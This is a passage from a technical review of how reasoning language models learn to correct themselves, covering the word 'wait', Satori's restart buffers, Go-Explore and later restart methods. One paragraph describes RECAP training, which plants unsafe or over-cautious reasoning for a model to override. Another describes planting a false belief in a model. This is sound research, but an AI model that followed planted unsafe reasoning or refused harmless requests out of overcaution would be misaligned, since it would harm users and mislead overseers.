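When the demonstrations contained all four behaviours, Llama came to use backtracking and verification more during reinforcement learning, and working backwards and setting subgoals less. When the demonstrations paired either of the last two with backtracking alone, it persisted through training.

Countdown suits backtracking unusually well because a player can tell with certainty whether an expression equals the target, and there are few ways to make progress other than trying combinations. On a competition problem, the model has no such test for its answer. Gandhi and colleagues did try a less specialised source of reflection by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages, filtered to contain more of the four behaviours. Llama then improved at Countdown about as much as Qwen did.

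Pretraining data can also help without being selected for reflection. Liu and colleagues gave the same Llama model further pretraining on mathematics data of this kind. After reinforcement learning, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 14.8% with one dataset and 20.7% with another, compared with 6.8% without the extra pretraining. Greater mathematical knowledge, or familiarity with the format of questions and answers, may explain much of that gain.

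### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues examined a much larger set of models in *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026), but tracked only the word "wait". They sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems from 120 models and counted how often the word appeared per 1,000 tokens, in any spelling. They treated it as absent if the rate was below 0.05.

Eighteen of the models came from zero-RL on base models that lacked the word "wait". The nine base models belonged to the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In 17 of the 18 runs, "wait" stayed below the threshold while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. The median gain for all 18, calculated from the accuracies in the paper, is about 41.4 points. One of the 17 models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reached 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

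The accuracy gains look larger than they are, because some prompts make a base model score badly. Qwen2.5-32B starts at 10.8% in one run and 50.4% in another, under different prompts. That doesn't affect the result about "wait", which is clearest among models trained from this same base:

| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo-32B | zero-RL | 83.8% | 0 |
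| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

Reasoning traces are solutions written out by another reasoning model, and fine-tuning on them introduces the word "wait" along with the rest of their style. Kou and colleagues classed 14 models as fine-tuned on such traces from a base model that didn't use "wait", and 13 of them used it afterwards. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, rarely wrote "wait" but used "but" 98 times and "perhaps" 28 times per 1,000 tokens.

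A base model can also pick up the word "wait" before any fine-tuning. OLMo-3's public checkpoints cover every stage of its training. After the main pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After *mid-training*, a later stage on more selective data, the rate was 4.03. The mid-training data included reasoning traces, which are the obvious source, but the comparison links the change only to the stage, not to particular documents. Accuracy also rose from 0.1% to 35.7% during mid-training, so much else changed too. Annotators examined 27 occurrences of "wait" from each stage and judged 2 to be reflective before mid-training and 15 after it, so nearly half of the later sample was not reflection.

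If a model already writes "wait", reinforcement learning may make it do so more often, depending on the training recipe. The released zero-RL version of OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 12.7 times per 1,000 tokens, up from 5.1 in its base model. Kou and colleagues trained the same base with their own version of GRPO, without a penalty for drifting from the original model, and after 400 steps the rate had fallen to 0.81 times the base's. At the same step, the released run had reached 1.58 times the base's rate.

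### An exception, and a word that disappeared

The one exception among the 18 runs was General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was latent in the base model because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with more reasoning and synthetic data. It is unclear whether that data contained reasoning traces.

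Behaviour they classify as "absent" can still occur occasionally. If responses average 1,000 tokens, one occurrence in 434,190 tokens is about one in every 430 responses. Reinforcement learning samples many thousands of responses, so some will contain the behaviour, but training may not reinforce it. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model themselves, the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 in the first 100 steps, stayed there until step 200, and was back at 0.03 by step 400. They ran this only once, so chance could account for some of the difference from General-Reasoner.

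They also trained a model to say "wait" by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it did not occur once in over three million tokens, although they had predicted that reinforcement learning would make it more frequent. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% over the same 400 steps.

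One possible reason "Wait" almost vanished is that training favoured shorter responses. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward, and average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767 as training went on. When Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, "Wait" again almost vanished, even from responses that finished within the limit. They conclude that the training penalised the word itself.

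In a parallel run of the original experiment, the sentences opened with the neutral "Next," instead of "Wait,". Reinforcement learning cut that word too, to 12% of its initial rate, so the effect seems less specific to "wait". Both words probably declined because they added little to the solutions. The solutions were already correct, so fine-tuning taught the model to write "Wait," without giving it much to check or change. The demonstrations that Gandhi and colleagues used, however, contained actual backtracking on a task where backtracking finds answers, and reinforcement learning kept it.

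A model may still reflect without writing "wait", as Kou and colleagues acknowledge. They checked whether "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check" had replaced "wait" at the start of sentences in their runs from Qwen2.5-Math, and none had. But Liu and colleagues found "double-check" and "re-evaluate" in the Qwen2.5 family before any reinforcement learning, and Gandhi and colleagues saw verification and backtracking increase in the same family during it. Late in the Countdown training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, which a search for reflective words would miss.

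OLMo-2 checkpoints could often recover from an error once Essential AI had written "Wait," for them, but they rarely write the word on their own. The 7-billion-parameter base model writes it only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and its fine-tuned and reinforcement-learned versions almost never do. Kou and colleagues also tested how planted errors affect the use of "wait", which is relevant to whether trained models notice their mistakes.

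### Satori's warm-up

Satori starts from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Kou and colleagues found almost no uses of the word "wait" in that model's outputs. Shen and colleagues added three special tokens to its vocabulary instead of relying on reflection to emerge by itself. Each token can open a reasoning step. After *continue*, the model builds on the previous step; after *reflect*, it pauses to check the earlier steps; and after *explore*, it starts on a different solution because it has found a flaw. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning is equivalent to using *continue* every time.

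A base model has never seen these tokens, so Shen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 demonstrations, a stage they call format tuning. Three other models produced the demonstrations:

1. The *generator*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, wrote 100 solutions to each problem. Shen and colleagues discarded those without a final answer and picked four correct and four incorrect ones at random.
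2. The *critic*, the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reviewed each of these with the reference solution in front of it. In an incorrect solution, it identified the first wrong step, explained the mistake in a sentence, and suggested an alternative in another. In a correct solution, it explained why the steps up to a randomly chosen point were right.
3. The generator continued from the reviewed step, using the critic's comments. If the new answer was still wrong, the critic reviewed it once more. Eight solutions and up to two rounds could yield 16 demonstrations per problem.
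4. A *reward model*, which scores the quality of a response, selected the best demonstration of each type. There were five types: no reflection, a check that finds nothing wrong, a check followed later by a correction, one correction, and two corrections.

The pipeline also inserted the special tokens, so that the critic's explanation of a mistake became a *reflect* step and its suggestion an *explore* step. In one published demonstration, A is the set of positive whole numbers x for which −x² + 3x ≥ 0, and B is the set of numbers x for which the logarithm of x to base ½ is at most 0. The task is to find which numbers are in both. In outline, the solution runs:

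1. Solving the first inequality gives every number from 0 to 3 for A.
2. *Continue*: solving the second gives every number from 1 upwards for B.
3. *Reflect*: 0 cannot be in A, because the problem allows only positive whole numbers.
4. *Explore*: A should be {1, 2, 3}.
5. *Continue*: B stays the same, so the answer is {1, 2, 3}.

The reflection was written by a different model from the one that made the oversight. The writer model was given the correct solution and told not to mention having it, and the result reads as if the first model had noticed its own oversight. Satori therefore learns from examples in which knowing the solution made it possible to reflect at the right place and reach the right verdict, but it will have to reflect without that knowledge. This may partly explain why its revisions did more harm than good until reinforcement learning.

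Knowing the answer can also lead the critic to invent reasons for it. In another published demonstration, a badly posed problem asks for the largest perfect square whose digits "form a valid English word". The generator answers 9801. The reflection rejects this because "zero" supposedly isn't a valid word here, and the *explore* step then proposes 961 as the next largest perfect square. The next largest is actually 9604 (98²), and even 9216 (96²), which contains no zero, is larger than 961. The pipeline keeps a revision only if it ends at the reference answer, so that answer was presumably 961. A model that imitates this example learns to abandon an answer for a bad reason.

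SRPO, a 2025 method for multimodal models, which take images as well as text, has a similar warm-up. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model in training learns from reflections that a more advanced multimodal model wrote on initial responses. Satori's first reflections also come from a stronger model. SRPO's reflections follow a complete first response, while Satori's can also interrupt a solution partway through.

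### What the demonstrations contributed

Shen and colleagues tested the value of the reflective demonstrations by removing the *reflect* and *explore* steps from them and keeping the rest of the training the same. Satori scored 85.6% on MATH500 and 46.6% on the harder OlympiadBench, while the model trained on the reduced demonstrations scored 84.4% and 42.7%. On AIME 2024, Satori scored 20% and the other model 10%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. The two were level on the easier GSM8K. Reflective demonstrations seem to help a 7-billion-parameter model modestly on harder problems, but we can't tell from these scores whether the model corrects itself better or makes better first attempts.

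Fine-tuning on more demonstrations worked less well than reinforcement learning. A version of the model fine-tuned on 300,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, scored 78.2% on MATH500, lower than Satori. It also did worse outside mathematics. For example, it scored 74.0% on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, while Satori scored 86.3%.

Demonstrations from a model already trained with reinforcement learning appear to be better than those from the original pipeline. Shen and colleagues used the finished Satori to generate 240,000 solutions, then fine-tuned two weaker base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Granite-3.1-8B, on them. Both models did better on average across the mathematics benchmarks than after fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations from the original pipeline. Satori generated its solutions without access to a critic or a reference answer, so any reflection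 in them came from Satori itself.

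## Restarting from partial solutions

After its warm-up, Satori can write reflections, but its revisions do more harm than good. Attempts that start from the problem alone give it little practice at correcting, because it usually follows an early mistake to a wrong answer, and when it reaches a right answer there was usually no mistake to correct. Shen and colleagues therefore also start training attempts from *restart states*, which are partial solutions from the model's earlier attempts, including failed ones.

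### The idea's origin in video games

The idea comes from *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019), an algorithm for games in which rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, a player has to take hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Most earlier algorithms gave the player extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues suggest two reasons why this often fails. The player may use up the extra reward on the way to a promising area, leave, and then have no incentive to go back (*detachment*). A player that does try to go back may never arrive, because the algorithm randomly changes some of its actions to encourage exploration, and one wrong move in a long sequence can be enough to miss the target (*derailment*).

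Go-Explore instead keeps an archive of the states it has reached. It picks one, returns to it without random changes, explores from there, and adds the new states it finds. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in a few shades of grey and treats screens that then look the same as one state. On the game Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged over 43,000 points, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier algorithms. On Pitfall, where no earlier algorithm had scored above zero, it averaged almost 60,000 with help from hand-written code that tracked the player's position and room.

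The easiest way to return to a state in a game is to reset to it, but researchers disagree about whether training should be allowed to do that. This is hardly an issue for a language model working on a mathematics problem, because the state is only text and copying the text restores it exactly.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, had already given a theoretical reason to spread the starting states widely. They assume that training can begin from states drawn from a chosen *restart distribution*, and they bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The bound grows with

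$$\max_s \frac{d_{\text{best}}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

where the numerator is how often the best policy visits state s, and μ(s) is how often training restarts there. If training starts only from the beginning, μ is zero for every later state, and this form of the bound guarantees nothing.

Shen and colleagues cite this result but leave a rigorous justification of their method to future work. Taken literally, the result supports restarting from correct partial solutions more than restarting from wrong ones. A perfect solver never makes a mistake, so it never visits a state that contains one, and the numerator is zero at those states. Restarting from wrong partial solutions is still useful in practice because a real model will make mistakes at test time and has to be able to continue from them.

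### What a restart changes

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time and never repairs a mistake. An attempt from the beginning succeeds 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. If the model restarts after eight correct steps, it succeeds 0.9², or 81%, of the time, and writes only two steps instead of ten. It therefore produces almost twelve times as many successes per step written, though those successes teach it only about the last two steps.

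When the model restarts from a wrong partial solution, rewarding a correct final answer rewards correction, because the model can't succeed without correcting the mistake, as long as the mistake is still there. The same reward mostly goes to solutions that needed no correction when the model starts from the bare problem. Restarting after a mistake doesn't make success more likely, though. In the earlier remainder problem, the model recovered from a partial solution with an error only 5% of the time.

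### Satori's algorithm, step by step

Shen and colleagues call their version "Restart and Explore". It prepares the restart states before reinforcement learning begins:

1. The format-tuned model writes eight solutions to each of about 550,000 problems, and a checker marks the final answers. Shen and colleagues keep the roughly 300,000 problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, which are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.
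2. For each of these problems, the algorithm picks one right and one wrong solution at random.
3. It removes up to two steps from the end of each solution, again at random.
4. It adds the *reflect* token to the end of what is left.
5. It stores the results in two restart buffers, a positive one for solutions that had ended correctly and a negative one for those that had not.
6. It merges both buffers with the original problems. This gives three starting states per problem, or about 900,000 in total.

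During training, the model writes one continuation from each state it is given. It receives a reward for the final answer, plus a bonus or penalty that depends on the buffer. The stored text is part of the prompt, so the update applies only to what the model writes after it, and a successful correction doesn't reinforce the mistake in the stored text.

The wrong solution to the remainder problem shows how this works. Divided into steps, it might run:

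1. Replace n by 2, which gives 4 × 6 × 8.
2. Multiply, which gives 192.
3. Divide by 7, which leaves remainder 1.
4. The answer is 1.

If the algorithm removes only the last step, the restart state ends with the false remainder and the *reflect* token. The model might write that 27 × 7 is 189, conclude that the remainder is 3, and answer correctly, or it might confirm the remainder of 1 and fail. Attempts from this state usually fail, so a correction has a large advantage.

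The pseudocode also seems to let the algorithm remove nothing. The restart state then contains the complete solution, and the model practises making a second attempt.

### The ablation

To test the restarts, Shen and colleagues trained a version of Satori without them. This also removed the bonus, which only applies to attempts that start from a buffer. In a separate experiment, they kept the restarts and set the bonus to zero, which helps separate the two effects. The table shows accuracy in per cent for all three versions of this 7-billion-parameter model from early 2025. The last two columns compare the full method with the version that has neither restarts nor bonus.

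| Benchmark (problems) | Neither | Restarts only | Restarts and bonus | Gain in problems | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (500) | 81.6 | 84.4 | 85.6 | +20 | 12 |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 45.2 | 48.9 | 46.6 | about +9 | 18 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 93.4 | 93.6 | 93.2 | −3 | 13 |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 57.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 | +4 | 4 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 0 | 3 |

The largest gain in percentage points, ten on AMC, amounts to four problems out of 40. The four-point gain on MATH500 is better evidence, at about 1.7 standard errors. Across all five benchmarks, the full method solves about 30 more problems out of 2,563, with a standard error of about 26. These standard errors are rough. They are probably too large in one respect, because they treat the two sets of results as independent although both models answered the same problems. They also leave out the variation between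 training runs, which makes them too small.

The version with restarts but no bonus solves about 43 more problems than the version with neither, mostly on OlympiadBench and MATH500. The gain therefore seems to come from the restarts rather than the bonus, though the evidence is thin.

Part of the gain could also come from extra training. Shen and colleagues made one pass over the starting states, and the buffers triple the number of states. Unless they matched the number of attempts, the version with restarts trained for longer. The scores measure only final accuracy, so the gain could come from better corrections or better first attempts.

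In a second round of training, Shen and colleagues dropped the restarts. They first fine-tuned the base model on 180,000 solutions written by the first Satori, reasoning that these already contained enough reflection. The resulting model did better on OlympiadBench (48.5%), AMC (72.5%) and AIME (23.3%) and worse on MATH500 (83.6%). The results show that a model can keep improving without restarts once it has learned to reflect. They don't show that restarts had become unnecessary, because Shen and colleagues also sampled more varied attempts in this round, and eight per problem instead of one.

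### Weaknesses of the algorithm

Removing the last steps can also remove the mistake. If the algorithm cuts two steps from the wrong solution to the remainder problem, the remaining work, 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, is correct. The state still goes into the negative buffer because the original attempt failed. If the model then divides correctly, it receives the bonus for correcting a mistake, even though the algorithm had already removed it.

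How often this happens depends on the length of the solution. With ten steps and a 10% chance of a mistake at each, 6% of failed attempts make their first mistake in the last step and 13% in the last two. With four steps, the figures are 21% and 45%. Satori's restarts therefore give better practice at correction on long solutions than on short ones. The positive buffer has a similar problem, since a solution can contain mistakes and still end at the right answer.

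The algorithm also supplies the *reflect* token. The update reinforces only what the model writes itself, so these attempts teach it how to continue after the token, but not when to write it. The model can learn when to reflect from attempts that start with only the problem, or from continuations in which it reflects again.

Restarts may still help with that decision indirectly. As the model gets better at using the *reflect* token, it gains more by writing one, and ordinary attempts can then reinforce the decision to write it, in line with Hanna and Corrado's result.

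Finally, the stored solutions get out of date, because the format-tuned model wrote them all before reinforcement learning began. As training goes on, the model practises correcting mistakes it may no longer make and gets less practice with its new ones. The update remains valid because the current model writes every continuation from these old starting states. Shen and colleagues also tried refilling the buffers during training, but the improved model produced too few wrong solutions.

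### Making sure there is a mistake to correct

Later methods restart at different points, chosen in different ways. *Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cuts failed attempts at half their length and uses the restarts to produce data for supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each of 3,000 hard problems, then writes five new continuations from the first half of each failed attempt. The method fine-tunes the model on the continuations that reach the right answer, but not on the first halves, so the model doesn't learn to imitate its own mistakes.

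Their models were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They compared the method with fine-tuning on the same number of solutions that were right from the start. The 7-billion-parameter model did better with the recovery data on all seven benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. On AIME 2025, it scored 37.5% instead of 34.7%.

Cutting at three quarters of the length instead of half gave worse results on five of the seven benchmarks, the same result on one, and a better result on AIME 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early cut makes the model deal with basic errors, while a late cut leaves it with reasoning too flawed to correct. But an early cut is also more likely to come before any mistake. In the ten-step example, 37% of failed attempts are still correct at the halfway point.

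Keeping only successful continuations makes this worse, because the model succeeds much more often when it has nothing to correct. If it finishes correctly 59% of the time from a correct first half and 5% of the time from a wrong one, about 87% of the continuations it keeps had no mistake to correct. These reasoning models probably recover more than 5% of the time, but even at 30%, more than half of the kept continuations would have had no mistake to correct. Much of the "recovery" data may therefore be ordinary correct solutions to problems the model finds hard.

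Chen and colleagues also applied the procedure again to continuations that had failed. Partial solutions that have failed twice are more likely to contain a real mistake. Including some examples from this second pass raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 33.3% to 43.3% with 10,000 training examples, but lowered it from 40.0% to 37.7% with 8,000.

The same figures weaken one of the paper's main claims. When fine-tuning on ordinary correct solutions increased from 8,000 to 10,000 examples, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 35.3% to 30.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to a lack of practice at recovering from errors. But without the second pass, their own method's accuracy also fell over the same range, from 40.0% to 33.3%.

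*MetaAct-RL* (Xi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restarts the model directly after a known mistake. The method first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of reasoning, criticising that reasoning and refining it. Some demonstrations contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. During reinforcement learning, half of the attempts start from the problem and half start just after such a wrong step.

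This method addresses most of Satori's weaknesses. The mistake stays in the restart state, and the model has to begin the criticism itself, since Xi and colleagues describe no added token. The method also adds the model's own successful attempts to the demonstrations during training, so the restart states don't all predate training. However, every restart state contains a mistake, so the model gets no practice at leaving correct work alone.

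Xi and colleagues also tested whether the location matters, using Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model from 2024. The table shows its percentage accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Restarts | AQuA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a mistake | 48.4 | 52.9 | 25.0 |
| At ordinary reasoning steps | 43.5 | 51.3 | 23.0 |
| None | 44.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |

Restarting at ordinary steps worked about as well as not restarting. Having less of the solution left to write was apparently not enough to help this model, which improved only when it restarted after a mistake. The differences are small, but on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, they are about two standard errors.

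The mix of steps changed too. After fine-tuning on the demonstrations, 31.9% of the model's steps were criticisms and 2.7% were refinements. Reinforcement learning with outcome reward alone reduced these shares to 25.4% and 1.2%, another case of reflection declining under that reward. The full method raised them to 37.2% and 8.8%, but it also rewards long correct answers, so the restarts may not account for all of the increase.

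Another way to guarantee a mistake is to insert one at the start of the attempt, as *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) does for safety training with a method called RECAP. If the request is harmful, the attempt begins with unsafe reasoning taken from a model with little or no safety training, and if it is harmless, the attempt begins with over-cautious reasoning. To earn a high reward, the model has to override this beginning and give an appropriate response. The flawed reasoning is inserted only during training, and the paper reports that the ability to recover carries over to ordinary requests.

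Planted mistakes don't run out as the model improves, and researchers know what is wrong with each one. But they are other models' mistakes, and the model in training might never make them itself. And if the planted reasoning is always wrong, the model can earn the reward by always going against it. That rule would fail on sound reasoning, so this kind of training also needs attempts that begin without planted text.

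### Restarting from a diagnosed step

The model can also look for the mistake itself. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model makes four attempts at a task and then writes a diagnosis of each one, in which it classifies the outcome, explains what went wrong, suggests an improvement and identifies the step where the problem began. Unless it rates the attempt a full success, it then tries again from that step with the diagnosis in its prompt. Shi and colleagues remove the diagnosis from the prompt before the update, so that the model learns to act as the diagnosis suggests without seeing it.

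The retry begins at the faulty step and replaces it, so the training example contains the good steps before the mistake and a better continuation, but not the mistake itself. This teaches the model to avoid the mistake rather than to notice and correct it afterwards. Shi and colleagues train diagnosis separately, by fine-tuning the model on diagnoses that led to a better result. Those diagnoses can use feedback from the task, such as error messages, so this isn't purely intrinsic self-correction.

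The original attempt and the retry share their first steps, so those steps can't explain why one did better. R3L therefore leaves them out of the update. It also gives extra weight to successful attempts, because failures would otherwise dominate on hard tasks.

R3L had the highest or joint highest score in 26 of 27 comparisons with other training methods on small Qwen models. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method scored 72.1% on GSM8K. The score fell to 70.6% when the update included the shared steps, and to 56.2% when Shi and colleagues also removed the retries. On MATH500, the scores were 42.4%, 41.0% and 38.9%. The retries thus contributed about 14 points on GSM8K but only about two on the harder MATH500 problems.

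How well this works depends on how well the model can diagnose its attempts. Averaged over training, 74% of Qwen2.5-7B's retries beat the original attempt on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only 27% did on competition mathematics. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 13% and 10%. Shi and colleagues don't report how often a fresh attempt without a diagnosis would have done better, so these rates overstate what the diagnoses contributed. In most runs, the retries brought almost no gain at first because the model hadn't yet learned to write useful diagnoses.

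By restarting partway through, R3L needed 28–34% fewer turns per training step on tasks with many steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha et al., 2026) reuses the procedure but saves more work by retrying at most the three worst of six attempts.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) leaves the mistake in place. It trains *agents*, models that act through software tools, for example to change a booking or set a spending limit. An agent's state includes the files and accounts it has already changed, so copying the conversation alone does not restore it. Like Go-Explore, the method therefore relies on an environment it can reset. It saves a snapshot after each action and returns to one of them.

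ReflectPO finds restart points in two ways. It compares attempts at the same task that begin identically and finds where different choices led to very different rewards. It then restarts the worst attempt shortly after it diverged. It also detects loops, in which the agent repeats the same actions with the same results, and restarts after the repetition. In both cases, a stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, and ReflectPO removes the hint before the update, as in R3L. The advantage of the new actions depends on how much more reward the restarted attempt earned than the original.

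On two benchmarks of tool use, the method raised the overall score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, from 39.6% to 45.4%. Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement learning method without restarts, reached 41.3%. A version that added only ReflectPO's more precise way of assigning credit reached 43.2%, so about half of the gain over Reinforce++ came from the restarts. Almost all of that half came from comparing attempts, and adding loops raised the score by only 0.09 points.

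Li and Cai also measured recovery directly by asking another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to find the agent's mistaken steps and judge whether the agent later corrected them. Before training, Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.7% of its mistaken steps. Reinforce++ reduced the number of mistakes but left the recovery rate almost unchanged. ReflectPO reduced mistakes further, and its recovery rate was about 2.5 percentage points higher than Reinforce++'s. Although ReflectPO is designed to teach recovery, the agent trained with it still failed to correct roughly four out of five of its mistaken steps.

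## Balancing correct and incorrect partial solutions

If every restart state contains a mistake, the model learns to fix errors but not to keep steps that are already correct. Satori therefore also restarts from correct partial solutions, where the model does best by continuing from them.

In the remainder problem, one restart state might end by incorrectly stating that 192 leaves remainder 1, and another by correctly stating that it leaves remainder 3. A model that always changes the last line may succeed from the first state but will fail from the second, while a model that never changes it may succeed only from the second. To succeed from both, a model has to check the division.

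### Training only on mistakes

Training a model only on its mistakes can teach it to overcorrect. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) planted a false belief in a model, which made it leave out an element equal to n when counting elements up to a limit n. The researchers then trained the model on cases where this belief gave the wrong answer, so every correction raised its count by one. The old belief gave the right answer on control questions with no element equal to n, but in one run the share of these questions on which the model counted too many elements rose from 7% to 46%. The side effect appeared in all four runs for this belief, but not for another belief with equally one-sided corrections.

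Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem when they used two methods to fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of attempts at competition problems. STaR samples two attempts in a row from the model and keeps the pairs in which the second corrects the first. Pair-SFT builds pairs by putting a right solution after a wrong one. They trained the model with each method on corrections alone, then on data that also included pairs of two right solutions. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

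| Training data | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR, corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT, corrections only | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding right pairs to STaR lowered the break rate from 35% to 4%, but it also lowered the fix rate from 12% to 6%. With Pair-SFT, the same addition stopped the model from fixing or breaking anything. Correct examples can protect right answers, but they can also teach the model never to revise. The experiment only compares data with and without right pairs, so it doesn't show what proportion of them would work best.

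The danger may be smaller in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the second solution in each pair, and when both are right, copying the first is an easy way to do that. From a correct restart state, the model doesn't have to match any particular continuation and can check the work, or even redo it, as long as it ends at the right answer.

### How Satori keeps the balance

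Satori's two buffers are equal in size, because Shen and colleagues keep only questions with both right and wrong solutions among the model's eight attempts, and take one of each. If the model solves a question with probability p, the question passes this filter with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

which is 99% for a question that the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 99% of the time. Some easy questions therefore get through, and each contributes a wrong solution as well as a right one. As a result, mistakes on easy questions make up a larger share of the negative buffer than of the mistakes the model actually makes.

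If the wrong solutions came mostly from hard questions and the right ones from easy questions, the model could learn to revise whenever a question looked hard. Satori's buffers take both solutions from the same question, so the question gives no clue to whether a partial solution is right, and the model has to examine the reasoning. The drawback is that difficulty is a useful clue at test time, and the buffers don't teach the model to use it.

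### Fixed and refilled buffers

Keeping the buffers balanced is harder during training. Shen and colleagues report that when they refilled the buffers after each round of PPO, most of the new restart states were correct, and the model didn't learn enough from the incorrect ones. They give no scores comparing this with fixed buffers, so we don't know how much difference refilling made.

The comparison also involved two changes at once, because the refilled buffer was both more recent and less balanced. Sampling until there are enough wrong attempts can balance a refilled buffer, but this takes more attempts as the model improves. If the model solves a question 90% of the time, it takes ten attempts on average to get a wrong one, and at 99% it takes a hundred.

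*Learning from Failures* (2026) balances recent attempts with less computation by reusing attempts that the current model has already made for ordinary training and asking the model to correct them. It takes successful and failed attempts in a set ratio, starting with problems of medium difficulty, which are most likely to supply both. The ratio can change during training. If "retention", presumably the share of correct answers that the model leaves correct, falls below a target, the method uses more successful attempts.

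There is evidence that training on fixed first attempts can make a model worse at correcting its own. As Kumar and colleagues trained a model with Pair-SFT, it got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first attempts, with a slight improvement even on new problems. But it got worse at correcting the first attempts it now wrote itself. The same thing happened in programming with the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that it could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

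These results come from supervised fine-tuning, where both the mistakes and the corrections are fixed in advance. In Satori only the partial solutions are fixed, so the mismatch may do less harm. Mixing first attempts from the original model with those of the model in training may also work. Kumar and colleagues did this in some of their reinforcement learning runs and report substantial benefits, especially when data was limited.

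### Why the share of wrong states matters

Suppose that a share q of the restart states is wrong, and that the model can fix or break them like first answers. If it never revises, it is right 1 − q of the time. With fix rate f and break rate b, revising changes accuracy by

$$qf - (1-q)b$$

If only 10% of the partial solutions are incorrect (q = 0.1), as in a buffer that has become mostly correct, a model that never revises gets 90% right, so perfect correction could add only 10 percentage points. At q = 0.5, perfect correction could add 50 points.

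The share of wrong states can also determine whether training encourages revision. Suppose a model fixes 30% of wrong states and breaks 5% of right ones. Revising raises its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points if half the states are wrong, but lowers it by 1.5 points if only a tenth are. Training on the mostly correct buffer would therefore push this model to revise less, even though its fix rate is six times its break rate.

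However, balance doesn't help every model. The untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash had a break rate about three times its fix rate, so revising would lower its accuracy by ten points on a balanced set. More than three quarters of the states would have to be wrong for revising to raise accuracy. A model this poor at revising needs other help first, such as demonstrations or a reward that favours correction.

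*Learning to Correct* (2026) describes a related problem in training with several attempts, where the model tries again only after a failure. As the model improves, fewer problems reach the second attempt, so second attempts contribute less to the update. The paper's method gives later attempts more weight to compensate, and the paper reports that this raises the share of problems solved within the allowed number of attempts. But since the model retries only when its answer was wrong, it never has to decide whether to keep an answer.

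### The cost of balance

A balanced buffer contains many more mistakes than a good model makes in ordinary use, and how a model should respond to a suspicious-looking step depends on how common mistakes are.

Suppose the model notices something odd in a partial solution. The strength of this evidence is how much likelier the model would be to notice it if the solution were wrong than if it were right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the solution is wrong are this ratio times q / (1 − q). If an unnecessary revision costs as much as a necessary one gains, the model should revise when the odds exceed 1, or when

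$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{right})} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

In balanced training, the threshold is 1, so any evidence that points to a mistake justifies revising. If one answer in ten is wrong, the threshold is 9.

| Share wrong (q) | Accuracy without revising | Most that correction can add | Evidence needed to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
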